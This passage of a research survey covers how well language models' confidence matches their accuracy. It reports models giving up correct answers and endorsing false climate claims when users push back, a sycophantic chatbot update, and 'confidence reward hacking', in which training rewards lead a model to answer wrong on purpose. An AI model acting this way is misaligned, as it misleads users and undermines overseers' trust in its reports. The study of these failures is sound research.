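A confidence method can be well calibrated even if it ignores the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated one that based its confidence on the difficulty of each question. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, although it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. They propose three further tests.

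Robustness measures whether confidence stays the same when only the instruction changes. The researchers asked each question under ten differently worded instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and kept the answers that meant the same as the first. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the confidences in those answers. They then averaged it over all questions and subtracted the average from 1.

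The stability test uses a single prompt and takes the largest group of answers with the same meaning from ten samples. The score is calculated in the same way as for robustness, so a score of 1 means that paraphrases of an answer always receive the same confidence.

Sensitivity measures whether confidence changes when the meaning does:

sensitivity = average of |D(largest, smallest) − D(largest, largest)|

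For each question, samples with the most common answer form one group, and samples with the least common answer form the other. D is the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from one group and an answer from the other. If seven samples give "Canberra" with 80% confidence each, and three give "Sydney" with 50% each, sensitivity for that question is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3.

None of the tests requires a known correct answer, so they are easy to run. But sensitivity measures only the size of a difference in confidence, not its direction, so a model that gave "Sydney" 80% and "Canberra" 50% would also score 0.3.

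The table shows averages over 11 models for six of the ten methods tested. In each cell, the first figure is for science questions and the second is for PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects.

| Method | ECE | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.05 |
| Hidden-state score | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| P(IK) | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Token probability | 0.08 / 0.39 | 0.17 / 0.20 |
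| P(True) | 0.15 / 0.33 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.15 / 0.61 | 0.03 / 0.07 |

The three best calibrated methods in the table gave almost the same confidence when the answer was different. Two of them summarise the model's internal activity in a single statistic. The third, P(IK) ("probability that I know"), uses a classifier trained on the model's internal activity at the end of the question, before any answer exists, so its confidence can't depend on the answer. In a pushback experiment, such a method could give a wrong answer the same confidence as the right one it replaced.

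All ten methods scored at least 0.89 on robustness and stability, but high scores are weak evidence that a method is good, because one that always returns 50% would score 1 on both. The high robustness of token probabilities, about 0.94, seems to conflict with the large shifts that Kim and Kang measured. The likely explanation is that all ten instructions told the model to give only a short answer. Kim and Kang saw the biggest change when they added such an instruction to a bare question, and much smaller changes when they varied a prompt that already contained it.

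Kim and Kang's own results also cast doubt on whether stated confidence is stable. They supplied answers and asked the models only for the probability that each was correct. The models gave correct answers 5.6 points more confidence than plausible wrong ones. On trivia questions, changing a correct answer from another valid spelling or name to the dataset's standard form raised confidence by 15 points, a larger effect than that of being correct.

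### Does stated confidence measure correctness?

Kumaran argues that stated confidence mostly reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer, which might explain why it responds so weakly to the answer itself. The evidence is that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later give its answer or say "I don't know" better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The models rated their confidence with no hint that this decision would follow.

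That difference alone doesn't establish the claim. Suppose a model's rating is a genuine but imprecise estimate of correctness, and the model abstains whenever the rating is below 60%. The rating would then predict perfectly whether the model abstains, but predict correctness only moderately.

Kumaran therefore removed from the ratings everything the token probabilities could account for and tested what was left. The remainder still predicted the decision in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. When Kumaran instead removed from the token probabilities everything the ratings could account for, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

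The internal activity of Gemma 4 31B also predicted whether the model would abstain. A simple classifier trained on the activity just after the answer, before the model had read anything about abstaining, predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar classifier for correctness reached only 0.66. With activity from before the answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal about the decision appeared after the model had answered. Kumaran also altered the activity along a direction linked to stated confidence but not to token probability, which changed how often the model abstained.

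These results rule out random error that affects only the rating, but not a mistaken judgment that affects both the rating and the decision. A model that mistakes an obscure city for a capital may state high confidence and choose to answer, and both would follow from a genuine but wrong estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate can still count as confidence. In these data, stated confidence contains a large component that is shared with the decision and unrelated to the truth, but "readiness to commit" is only one interpretation of that component.

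The argument is also less complete for models that reason at length before answering. Their ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations. But in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran had both ratings and token probabilities, the ratings predicted correctness better, probably because the final token's probability captures little of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning. For these models, stated confidence may be the better guide to correctness despite its flaws.

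An ECE measured from stated confidence remains valid as a description of what users receive. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, the model is overconfident by 20 points, whatever produced the 90% figure. But the reason stated confidence drops after pushback is uncertain, since the drop may reflect less willingness to defend the answer rather than a lower estimate that it is true. Comparing the drop with Bayes' rule is then also doubtful, because the rule applies to probabilities of being right, not to willingness.

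Stated confidence held steady in RiskEval as the penalty changed, but the models' willingness to answer hardly changed either, so the result doesn't show whether confidence changes with willingness. A more informative experiment would change willingness while keeping the evidence the same, for instance by raising the reward for abstaining, and check whether stated confidence falls too. Measuring token probabilities in the same conversations would help where they are available. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that stated confidence and token probabilities together predicted abstention better than either did alone, so neither fully substitutes for the other.

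### The case for one standard protocol

If wording and scoring can move ECE this much, there is a good argument for keeping them the same across models. Suppose one laboratory reports an ECE of 0.10 for its model and another reports 0.25 for a different model, each using its own prompt. The difference could come entirely from the prompts. If both laboratories use the same questions, instruction, confidence signal and scoring program, differences in these can't explain the gap. Neither laboratory can then try several prompts and publish the most flattering result. Shared test suites such as HELM, which measures calibration, have made this practical.

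Xia, Ulmer and colleagues criticize single measurements but consider ordinary calibration measures sufficient in controlled settings where prompts are fixed and answers vary little. A hospital that sends every query through the same form, for example, mainly needs to know how well calibrated the model is with that form. Kim and Kang, who also criticize single measurements, want researchers to fix and report the procedure before they compare anything.

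A standard protocol can therefore support the claim that one model is better calibrated than another under that protocol, or that a new version has improved on the last, but it can't support a general ranking. On the search queries, Gemma 2 27B had an ECE of 0.45 with both the verbalized and zero-shot prompts. One of the other four large models had an ECE of 0.51 with the verbalized prompt and 0.41 with the zero-shot prompt, so which of the two was better calibrated depended on the prompt. A standard protocol also can't show whether calibration after pushback has improved or got worse.

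Giving every model the same prompt doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Mistral 7B almost never replied to one prompt with a readable number. If that prompt had been the standard, the protocol would have measured the model's formatting instead of its calibration. A standard prompt can also distort comparisons over time, because developers may train new models on similar prompts. Scores would then improve faster than calibration in ordinary use.

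Models can be compared under more than one condition, as long as the conditions are the same for every model. The small-model audit used the same five prompt variants for every model and 500 questions per task, for a total of 12,500 answers per model, all run on a single graphics card. A protocol could likewise fix a plain question, a neutral follow-up and several kinds of pushback, and report a separate result for each.

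## Observation of deployed systems and their users

In a test, researchers decide how many questions come with pushback or a neutral follow-up, but in ordinary use people decide this themselves, and many of their questions have no answer key. Most evidence from outside the laboratory is therefore about changed answers or people's impressions, not calibration.

### Climate facts under pressure

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report on AI and climate information at the COP31 climate conference. It covers up to 33 leading models. In one test, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming to be experts, and finally by citing fabricated evidence.

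Every model changed some answers when users disagreed, and some models endorsed false claims, such as that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points and that about eight in ten of the concessions came at the first disagreement. *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) instead reports that eight in ten systems changed their responses. Das's version is more likely to be correct, since Global Issues also gives the figure as a share of the answers that changed.

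If so, the first objection accounted for about 26 points of the 33-point drop (80%), and the two stronger kinds of pressure accounted for about 7. The pressure escalated in a fixed order, so the fabricated evidence was used only against answers that had survived the earlier challenges. The figures therefore don't show that fabricated evidence is less persuasive than mild disagreement.

The researchers challenged only right answers, so changing an answer could only make it worse. Real users also object to wrong answers, and laboratory pushback studies found that models correct some of these. The test therefore estimates how easily a mistaken user can persuade a model to abandon a right answer, but it doesn't measure whether objections do more harm than good overall.

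The reported figures also say nothing about confidence. If it fell as much as accuracy did, the models could have stayed calibrated.

*I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) points out that the report scores all 33 models on climate knowledge but gives no results by model for the pushback test, and names only two of the 15. Illingworth ran a small version of the test, with three false claims and nine conversations each for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. None of the chatbots changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by saying the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, four times after he had claimed to be a climate scientist.

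Nine conversations are too few to show that a particular tool doesn't abandon right answers when challenged. A tool that gives up 26% of its right answers at the first objection would still have about a 7% chance of making no concessions in nine conversations. Luck probably doesn't explain the lack of concessions in 27 conversations, but these covered only three claims, which may have been easier to defend than the ones in the report.

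TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes another informal test, by the presenter Mikah Sargent. GPT-6 kept saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia after three objections, and that 51 isn't prime after three more. Sargent also asked it which of two friends was more to blame for a missed birthday dinner. It firmly chose one. After two objections that added no facts about the dinner, it said that friend was more to blame "though only slightly". The model sounded much less sure, but a count of changed answers would miss this because it still blamed the same friend. The question has no agreed answer, so nobody can say which level of confidence was better calibrated.

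The climate report also tested five models in 13 languages (Heath, 2026, *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*). Average accuracy was 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. If the models had stated 88.6% confidence in every language, they would have been overconfident by about ten points in Swahili. Errors in other languages may offset this one in a worldwide average, but someone who always writes in Swahili would still get overconfident answers.

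### What developers publish

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the tests they ran on the model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a separate section on sycophancy, with one test that uses fixed prompts and another that uses an automated auditor. The abstract of the *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* lists tests of honesty separately from the investigations of sycophancy, which are part of a broader alignment assessment.

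OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The chapter's only subsection covers performance in cases flagged by users. No heading in this chapter or the one on alignment mentions calibration or sycophancy, so none indicates a test of calibration after pushback, though the text under the headings could still contain a calibration figure.

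A hallucination rate is no substitute for a calibration measurement. The Next Web (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. Suppose for simplicity that all other answers are right and that the model always states 90% confidence. It would go from being overconfident by 2.2 points to being underconfident by 5.8, so its expected calibration error (ECE) would more than double even though it made far fewer mistakes.

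OpenAI and Anthropic already separate conversational conditions when they test for harmful behaviour. OpenAI evaluates single-message and multi-turn jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules) separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, on single requests and on longer conversations. In the longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. A single average over all these conversations could have hidden the decline. Calibration results could also be reported separately for each condition.

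### How often users object, hint or mention stakes

A pooled calibration score depends on how often users object, suggest answers or mention stakes, but surveys give only indirect evidence of how often they do. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. About 81% said they had received false or inaccurate responses in the previous 30 days, and 19% said this happened quite often or very often. Many users therefore have reason to object, but the survey didn't ask whether they do so in the chat or just look elsewhere.

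Users most often checked a chatbot's response by searching online, reading the sources it provided and seeing what other people had written. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods. Most studies of verbalized confidence therefore measure calibration under a prompt that ordinary users seldom write.

Stakes also matter to users. When asked about health advice, 79% said it was important to know if the chatbot wasn't confident, compared with 42% for role-playing, entertainment or games. These figures don't show how often prompts mention the stakes, because a person can worry about a drug dose without saying so in the prompt.

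The effect of such messages in ordinary use is also uncertain. KhudaBukhsh, whose group at Rochester Institute of Technology studied conversational pressure using films and novels, writes that scholars don't know how AI might respond to such pressure in broader and more complex settings.

### Why chat logs rarely reveal calibration

Logs of real conversations could help researchers estimate how often users object to an answer or suggest one, because a reader or a classification program can recognise many of these cases. Calibration is harder to measure because every answer needs a confidence level and a judgement of whether it is correct.

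Chats seldom include a confidence figure. A researcher could give the logged conversation to the same model and calculate the token probabilities of its reply, or ask for a percentage in a separate copy of the conversation. Both methods work only while the same version of the model and any hidden instructions it was given are still available.

Judging whether replies are correct is the bigger obstacle. About half of the people in the survey by Warren and colleagues had used chatbots for research or recommendations, 39% for writing or editing, and 35% for ideas. Many of these requests have no single right answer, and checking the replies to the others may take an expert.

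Counting an answer as right unless the user objects can distort measured calibration. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence and 800 are right. Users dispute half of the 200 wrong answers and mistakenly dispute 40 right ones. This method would count the 860 undisputed answers as right, so the model would look underconfident by six percentage points although it is perfectly calibrated.

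User satisfaction is least reliable as a measure of correctness in conversations with pushback, because a sycophantic model may give in to a mistaken user. If the user then thanks the model, the log shows a satisfied user even though the answer is wrong. TWiT.tv describes a Stanford-led study in which people trusted an agreeable AI more than a less agreeable one, but rated the two as similarly objective. It also reports that in April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw it three days later. One of the changes was to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and OpenAI acknowledged that such feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

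Answers that users flag as wrong have a different bias. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and users flag 20 of those and 10 correct ones, two thirds of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers. Flagged answers are useful for finding faults, but they leave out the 30 errors that nobody noticed, perhaps partly because those answers sounded confident.

Even with perfect knowledge of correctness, comparing conversations with and without objections could mislead, because the two groups contain different questions and different people. Here is an example in which objections never change an answer, and users object to hard questions more often but don't otherwise distinguish right answers from wrong ones:

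| Questions | Answers | Right | With an objection | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 450 | 20 | 18 |
| Hard | 500 | 250 | 150 | 75 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 170 | 93 |

The model is right in 55% of the conversations where the user objects and 73% of the others. If it always states 70% confidence, it is overconfident by 15 points in the first group and underconfident by 3 points in the second. These gaps accurately describe what the users received, but the objections didn't cause the overconfidence, and training the model to resist them wouldn't remove it.

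Researchers could separate the two explanations by replaying real questions from the logs, each with and without the objection, and having someone check the answers. With 400 checked answers in each group and accuracy near 70%, the 95% interval for each group's accuracy is about ±4.5 points, which is narrow enough to detect the larger failures seen in the laboratory experiments. Checking 800 answers about law or medicine would be expensive, which may be why researchers prefer trivia questions.

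### How people read a confidence score

A chatbot could also show users a confidence figure next to each reply. Warren and colleagues tested the effect of this on 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one exchange about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's reply was either right or wrong, and one of the wrong replies gave a starting dose five times too high.

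Some participants saw no indicator or only sources. Others saw high or low confidence, expressed as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence accompanying the sources. The researchers assigned the confidence levels at random, so high confidence was no sign that a reply was right. Participants then rated the reply's accuracy from 1 to 5:

| Replies compared | Average ratings | Difference |
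|---|---|---|
| High / low confidence | 3.77 / 3.62 | 0.15 |
| Right / wrong | 3.77 / 3.62 | 0.15 |

An arbitrary confidence level influenced people as much as whether the reply was correct. Both effects were small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. They didn't interact significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that people discounted high confidence when the reply was wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators had less influence on medical questions, but the interaction with topic wasn't significant for perceived accuracy either.

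People's trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points after they learned its reply was right and fell by 1.42 points after they learned it was wrong. Across right and wrong replies combined, trust fell by 0.57 points with a high-confidence indicator and 0.41 points with a low-confidence one. The researchers interpret the larger drop as a penalty for confident errors. Part of the difference may arise because high confidence had made people's first impressions more favourable, so their trust started higher.

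People also disagree about what the number means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. For a reply with 20 statements, "85% confident" could mean an 85% chance that all of them are true, or that three are false. A calibrated figure is trustworthy only if the reader gives it the same meaning that the researchers used to calculate it.

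These findings are a reason for caution about displaying a score that is accurate only on average. In the running example, someone who has just objected would see 80% next to an answer with a 70% chance of being right. To correct for this, they would have to know that the score is too high after an objection. The participants' ratings barely distinguished right replies from wrong ones, so most users probably couldn't make up for the error by judging the answer themselves.

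The experiment may understate or overstate how much such a display influences users in practice. Participants saw only one exchange and had no decision to make, whereas regular users could learn from experience how far to trust the figure. But they would learn most from the kinds of conversation they have most often, and might apply what they learned to other kinds where it doesn't hold.

Because people react badly to confident errors, Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. In this example, showing 70% instead of 80% would match the chatbot's accuracy after pushback, but it would understate its accuracy on plain questions by 20 points, since 90% of those answers are correct. Lower displayed confidence also made people rate correct replies as less accurate, so this caution would be a drawback whenever the first answer was good.

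## Attempts at repair: recalibrating for the condition

A chatbot could correct its confidence for the conversation, displaying, for example, 90% on plain questions and 70% after pushback, instead of showing everyone a cautious figure. Several research groups have built corrections that could do this, and their results are also evidence about pooled calibration. If taking the condition into account makes a correction more accurate on new questions, the pooled correction must have left something out. A lack of improvement doesn't show that the pooled correction was complete, since a repair can also fail for lack of data.

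### SyRoUP: a separate curve for each user behaviour

SyRoUP, which Sicilia and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds the user's behaviour to the formula for Platt scaling:

log(p̂ / (1 − p̂)) = αz + β + γ₁·u + z(γ₂·u)

As before, z is the raw score and p̂ is the corrected probability. The new term u is a list with one entry for each user behaviour: no suggestion, a suggestion without stated confidence, a suggestion made "20% sure", and a suggestion made "80% sure". The entry for what the user did is 1 and the others are 0, so γ₁·u and γ₂·u each pick out a single number. The first shifts the curve for that behaviour and the second changes its slope.

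In the running example, every answer has a confidence of 80%, or log-odds of 1.39. Adding 0.81 to the log-odds on plain questions raises the confidence to 90%, and subtracting 0.54 after pushback lowers it to 70%. Ordinary Platt scaling has to assign the same confidence in both conditions.

The table compares the two methods on factual questions, using token probabilities and equal numbers of answers with and without a suggestion. The last two columns are Brier skill scores, so higher is better.

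| Suggestions that were correct | Accuracy without / with suggestion | Platt scaling | SyRoUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% / 43% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| 25% | 57% / 54% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| 75% | 57% / 74% | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| 100% | 57% / 84% | 2.0% | 13.1% |

SyRoUP gained most where suggestions changed accuracy most, and almost nothing where they barely changed it. Much of the gain probably comes from knowing each condition's average accuracy. In the last row, a forecaster who ignored the model's confidence and always predicted 57% without a suggestion and 84% with one would have a skill score of about 9%. SyRoUP still improves on the pooled curve, but the gain doesn't mean it is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones within a condition.

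SyRoUP also depends on the user's behaviour being informative. On the forecasting task, Sicilia and colleagues simulated users who were right 80% of the time when they said they were "80% sure" and 20% of the time when they said "20% sure". With token probabilities as the confidence signal, SyRoUP's skill score was 5.0%, compared with −0.6% for Platt scaling. When users' suggestions were right half the time regardless of their stated confidence, SyRoUP scored 0.2% and Platt scaling −0.1%. With the model's own ratings as the confidence signal, SyRoUP did slightly worse than Platt scaling for these users, though the difference was within the variation between random splits of the data.

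### MTCal: learning the accuracy of each turn

MTCal, the calibrator that Zhang and colleagues built, corrects confidence separately for each turn of a conversation:

1. Collect conversations with known correct answers, and sort the replies from each turn into bins by their token probability.
2. Calculate the share of correct replies in each combination of turn and bin.
3. Train a small network to predict that share from the language model's internal activity. The language model itself doesn't change.

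If 24 of the 40 second-turn replies in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 are right, the network learns to give all 40 a confidence near 0.6. It isn't given the turn each reply comes from, so it has to infer this from the internal activity.

The most useful comparison is with DCal, which uses the same network but pools all turns when it calculates the shares. These are the ECEs of second replies on TriviaQA, in percent:

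| Correction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 33.4 | 15.5 |
| Platt scaling | 26.4 | 28.9 | 10.0 |
| DCal (turns pooled) | 21.3 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| MTCal (turns separate) | 2.3 | 3.1 | 9.2 |

For Llama, DCal had an ECE of 8.4% over all replies, which looks acceptable, but 21.3% on second replies. Changing only the training target reduced the second-reply ECE to 2.3%. With 1,000 test questions, even a perfectly calibrated model could easily get an ECE of about 2% by chance, so there was little error left to remove. The reduction is strong evidence that the pooled correction had missed a difference between turns. The evidence is weaker for Gemma, where plain Platt scaling did almost as well as MTCal.

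A low ECE doesn't show that the new confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, since a network that only recognised the turn could also have a low ECE. Llama's Brier score over all replies improved only from 0.222 to 0.200, and the results don't include AUROC.

Omitting the conversation when calculating token probabilities also reduced the ECE of Llama's second replies to 8%, without any training. The same method left Qwen's ECE at 25%, so MTCal's training had a much larger advantage over it for Qwen.

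### ConfChat: using confidence to choose words

MTCal leaves the model's answers as they are. Zhang and colleagues therefore also built ConfChat, which uses the corrected confidence while the model is writing. At each step it takes the five most probable tokens, asks MTCal for the confidence that would go with each, and calculates

score = 0.4 × token probability + 0.6 × confidence

A token with a probability of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.7 scores 0.54, so it beats one with a probability of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.4, which scores 0.44. From the second turn on, ConfChat also considers the candidates from the first turn. If a token is a candidate in both turns, ConfChat adds its two scores, which favours the original answer.

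ConfChat improved the accuracy of first replies by 1.3% on average and kept accuracy relatively stable as users continued to object. It did better than a prompt warning the model about misleading users, and better than writing the model's earlier confidence into the conversation.

This test suited a method that favours first answers. Few of the objections proposed an answer, and those that did usually proposed a wrong one, so keeping the first answer was nearly always safe. A model should change its answer when a user offers a valid correction, but the reported accuracies don't show whether ConfChat would do so.

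*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating (2026)* argues that repairs for sycophancy should be tested for whether they make models worse at updating on genuine evidence. Before any repair, the four models it tested gave up between 17% and 74% of their right answers under pressure, but they also corrected roughly half or more of their wrong answers when given genuine evidence. Presenting the same evidence as the user's own claim lowered the correction rate by 7 to 15 percentage points. A repair that makes models discount whatever users say could lower it further.

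### Multicalibration with topics and reasoning

SyRoUP and MTCal correct for non-overlapping conditions that the researchers chose in advance. Multicalibration can handle overlapping groups, but someone still has to define them.

Detommaso and colleagues did this in two ways. They converted prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and grouped similar ones together. They also had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it was ambiguous or required high-school knowledge. The starting confidence was P(True), and the table shows the average Brier scores of four models with the first kind of group:

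| Questions | Uncorrected | One curve for all | Original multicalibration | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

Nearly all the improvement came from fitting one curve to all the answers. The original multicalibration algorithm did worse than that curve because it overfitted. The improved version corrects larger sets of answers at a time, fits a curve within each set instead of a constant shift, and stops when its Brier score on separate data no longer improves. Its advantage over the single curve was at most 0.004 on these three datasets.

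The gain was clearer within some topics. On MMLU questions about security, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 39 points before correction, 19 with one curve and 15 with the improved algorithm, this time using the yes-or-no groups. On law questions, both methods left a gap of between 9 and 10 points. Hansen and colleagues similarly found that ordinary recalibration often produced most of the improvement.

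Fedorova and colleagues got a larger gain by adding groups based on the model's written reasoning. Qwen3-8B answered questions from four datasets, and a second model read only the reasoning and answered ten questions about it. These included whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty, treated several answers as plausible or corrected an earlier claim. The algorithm then used these groups, topic groups or both. The table shows Brier scores on new questions:

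| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one correction for all) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15%. The reasoning groups were more informative than the topics, except on PopQA.

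Neither study tested pushback or suggestions, although answers given after the user has objected could be treated as a group like any other. Grouping answers by whether the reasoning defers to the user may be less reliable, because the explanations that Sicilia and colleagues examined rarely mentioned the user's suggestion.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence during training

Unlike all of these corrections, reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model answers many questions, a program scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. With a calibration reward, the score depends partly on how well the stated confidence matches the outcome.

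Subtracting the Brier penalty lets a model earn the highest possible reward, 0, by deliberately giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. A model that honestly states 70% can expect a reward of −0.21. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking.

Adding one point for a correct answer closes the loophole. If the model has a chance p of being right and states it honestly, its expected reward is

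p − p(1 − p) = p²

which increases with p, so it pays to give the best answer available. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward becomes p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below one half, so on hard questions the model does better by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with each of these rewards. One dataset, a version of HotpotQA, asks questions about supplied texts, some of which the researchers had removed to make the questions harder. Accuracy afterwards was:

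| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With the double penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Training with such a reward on conversations with pushback might likewise teach the model to give up where it already performed poorly.

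A sound reward can still produce confidence that hardly varies. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that training Qwen3-8B with the combined reward lowered its ECE but didn't improve its AUROC. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on another, yet average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This happened because reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces. Before training, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%, so there were few chances to reward low confidence when it would have scored better.

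The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of training before reinforcement learning, using examples with a wider range of confidences. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer's target confidence is halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. The training examples cover all target values equally, and the model learns reasoning only from the right answers. Starting reinforcement learning from the resulting model improved both calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods.

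CalibSFT was tested on 16 sets of questions, including general reasoning questions unlike the mathematics used in training, and with several formats for stating confidence. Other studies stayed closer to their training conditions. Tan and colleagues trained and tested on the same datasets in their main experiments, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence (2026)* used the same instruction for stating confidence in training and testing. *CalibraRL (2026)* trained on one dataset and tested on others, but it reports its improvement in ECE only for questions the model answered. Its training also rewarded abstention, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out difficult questions.

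These tests use new questions or formats but don't include users who object or suggest answers. A model could learn to state accurate percentages in response to a standard instruction and still become overconfident when someone argues with it.

### Transfer to new questions and new kinds of pressure

Zhang and colleagues trained MTCal on trivia and tested it on science questions and search queries. It did only slightly worse than when they trained it on the new material directly, and clearly better than Platt scaling. This suggests that MTCal can handle new subjects, but the objections in the test came from the same eight types as in training, so its performance on other types is untested.

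The results of Fedorova and colleagues show how badly a correction can transfer even without any argument. Qwen3-8B got 83% of the MMLU questions right but only 21% of those in PopQA. The table shows Brier scores when the researchers fitted a correction on one of these datasets and used it on the other:

| Correction | From PopQA to MMLU | From MMLU to PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.382 |
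| One correction for all | 0.439 | 0.464 |
| Topics | 0.432 | 0.468 |
| Reasoning | 0.240 | 0.245 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.269 | 0.259 |

Correcting for topics was worse than making no correction in both directions. The reasoning groups transferred better, probably because an expression of uncertainty is a warning sign in any subject. The combined correction beat the uncorrected scores in 11 of the 12 pairings of the four datasets, failing only from PopQA to MMLU.

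Correcting for the condition can even do more harm than a pooled correction if users change. Sicilia and colleagues didn't test this, because they refitted SyRoUP for each mix of right and wrong suggestions, but their accuracies allow a rough calculation. Suppose a developer fits SyRoUP on users whose suggestions are always right, and then meets users whose suggestions are always wrong. If the raw confidences stay similar, SyRoUP would give answers after a suggestion about 84% confidence and Platt scaling about 71%, although only 43% are right. SyRoUP would be more overconfident, by 41 points compared with 28, because it was fitted on data in which a suggestion made a right answer more likely.

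Corrections that read a model's internal activity face a similar problem. Tran trained a simple classifier to recognise correct first answers and left it unchanged for the rest of the conversation. When Qwen 2.5 7B repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again, the classifier's confidence rose on 79 of 80 questions. It also rose when the model switched to the right answer, so the classifier seemed to follow whatever answer the model settled on. The pattern held on new questions for this model, and there was some support for it in Llama 3 8B but not in four other models. MTCal avoids part of this problem by training on later turns too.

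*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation (2026)* found a more extreme change in a Gemma model. The researchers replayed conversations about consciousness and chakras and tracked an internal signal that normally separates true statements from false ones. The signal stayed roughly the same for general facts but reversed for questions about the conversation's subject. A calibrator that relied on this signal could therefore pass a test on general facts and still fail on the subject being discussed.

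### Recognising the condition

In an experiment, the researchers know whether the user objected. A deployed system has to work this out, and mistakes can leave some users worse off. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of objections in the running example and mistakes 10% of plain questions for objections. With 500 of each, the calculation is:

| Classifier's label | Plain questions | Answers after pushback | Share correct |
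|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 450 | 100 | 86% |
| Pushback | 50 | 400 | 72% |

A correction fitted to these labels would give 86% confidence to the 100 answers with a missed objection. Only 70% of those answers are right, so they would be overconfident by 16 points instead of 10. For the other 400 answers after pushback, the gap would shrink to two points. The correction would halve the average gap after pushback, but it would make the confidence figures less reliable for users who objected in an unusual way.

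MTCal needs no separate classifier, but it needs access to the model's internal activity, which outside users of commercial models don't have. Every method here also needs answers already labelled right or wrong. A curve like SyRoUP's may need only a modest number for each behaviour, while multicalibration with many groups can need thousands. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that another language model could supply missing labels, but warn that its judgments may differ from people's. If that model is also swayed by the user's argument, it could mark wrong answers as right in the conversations that need correcting.

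### When the answer itself gets worse

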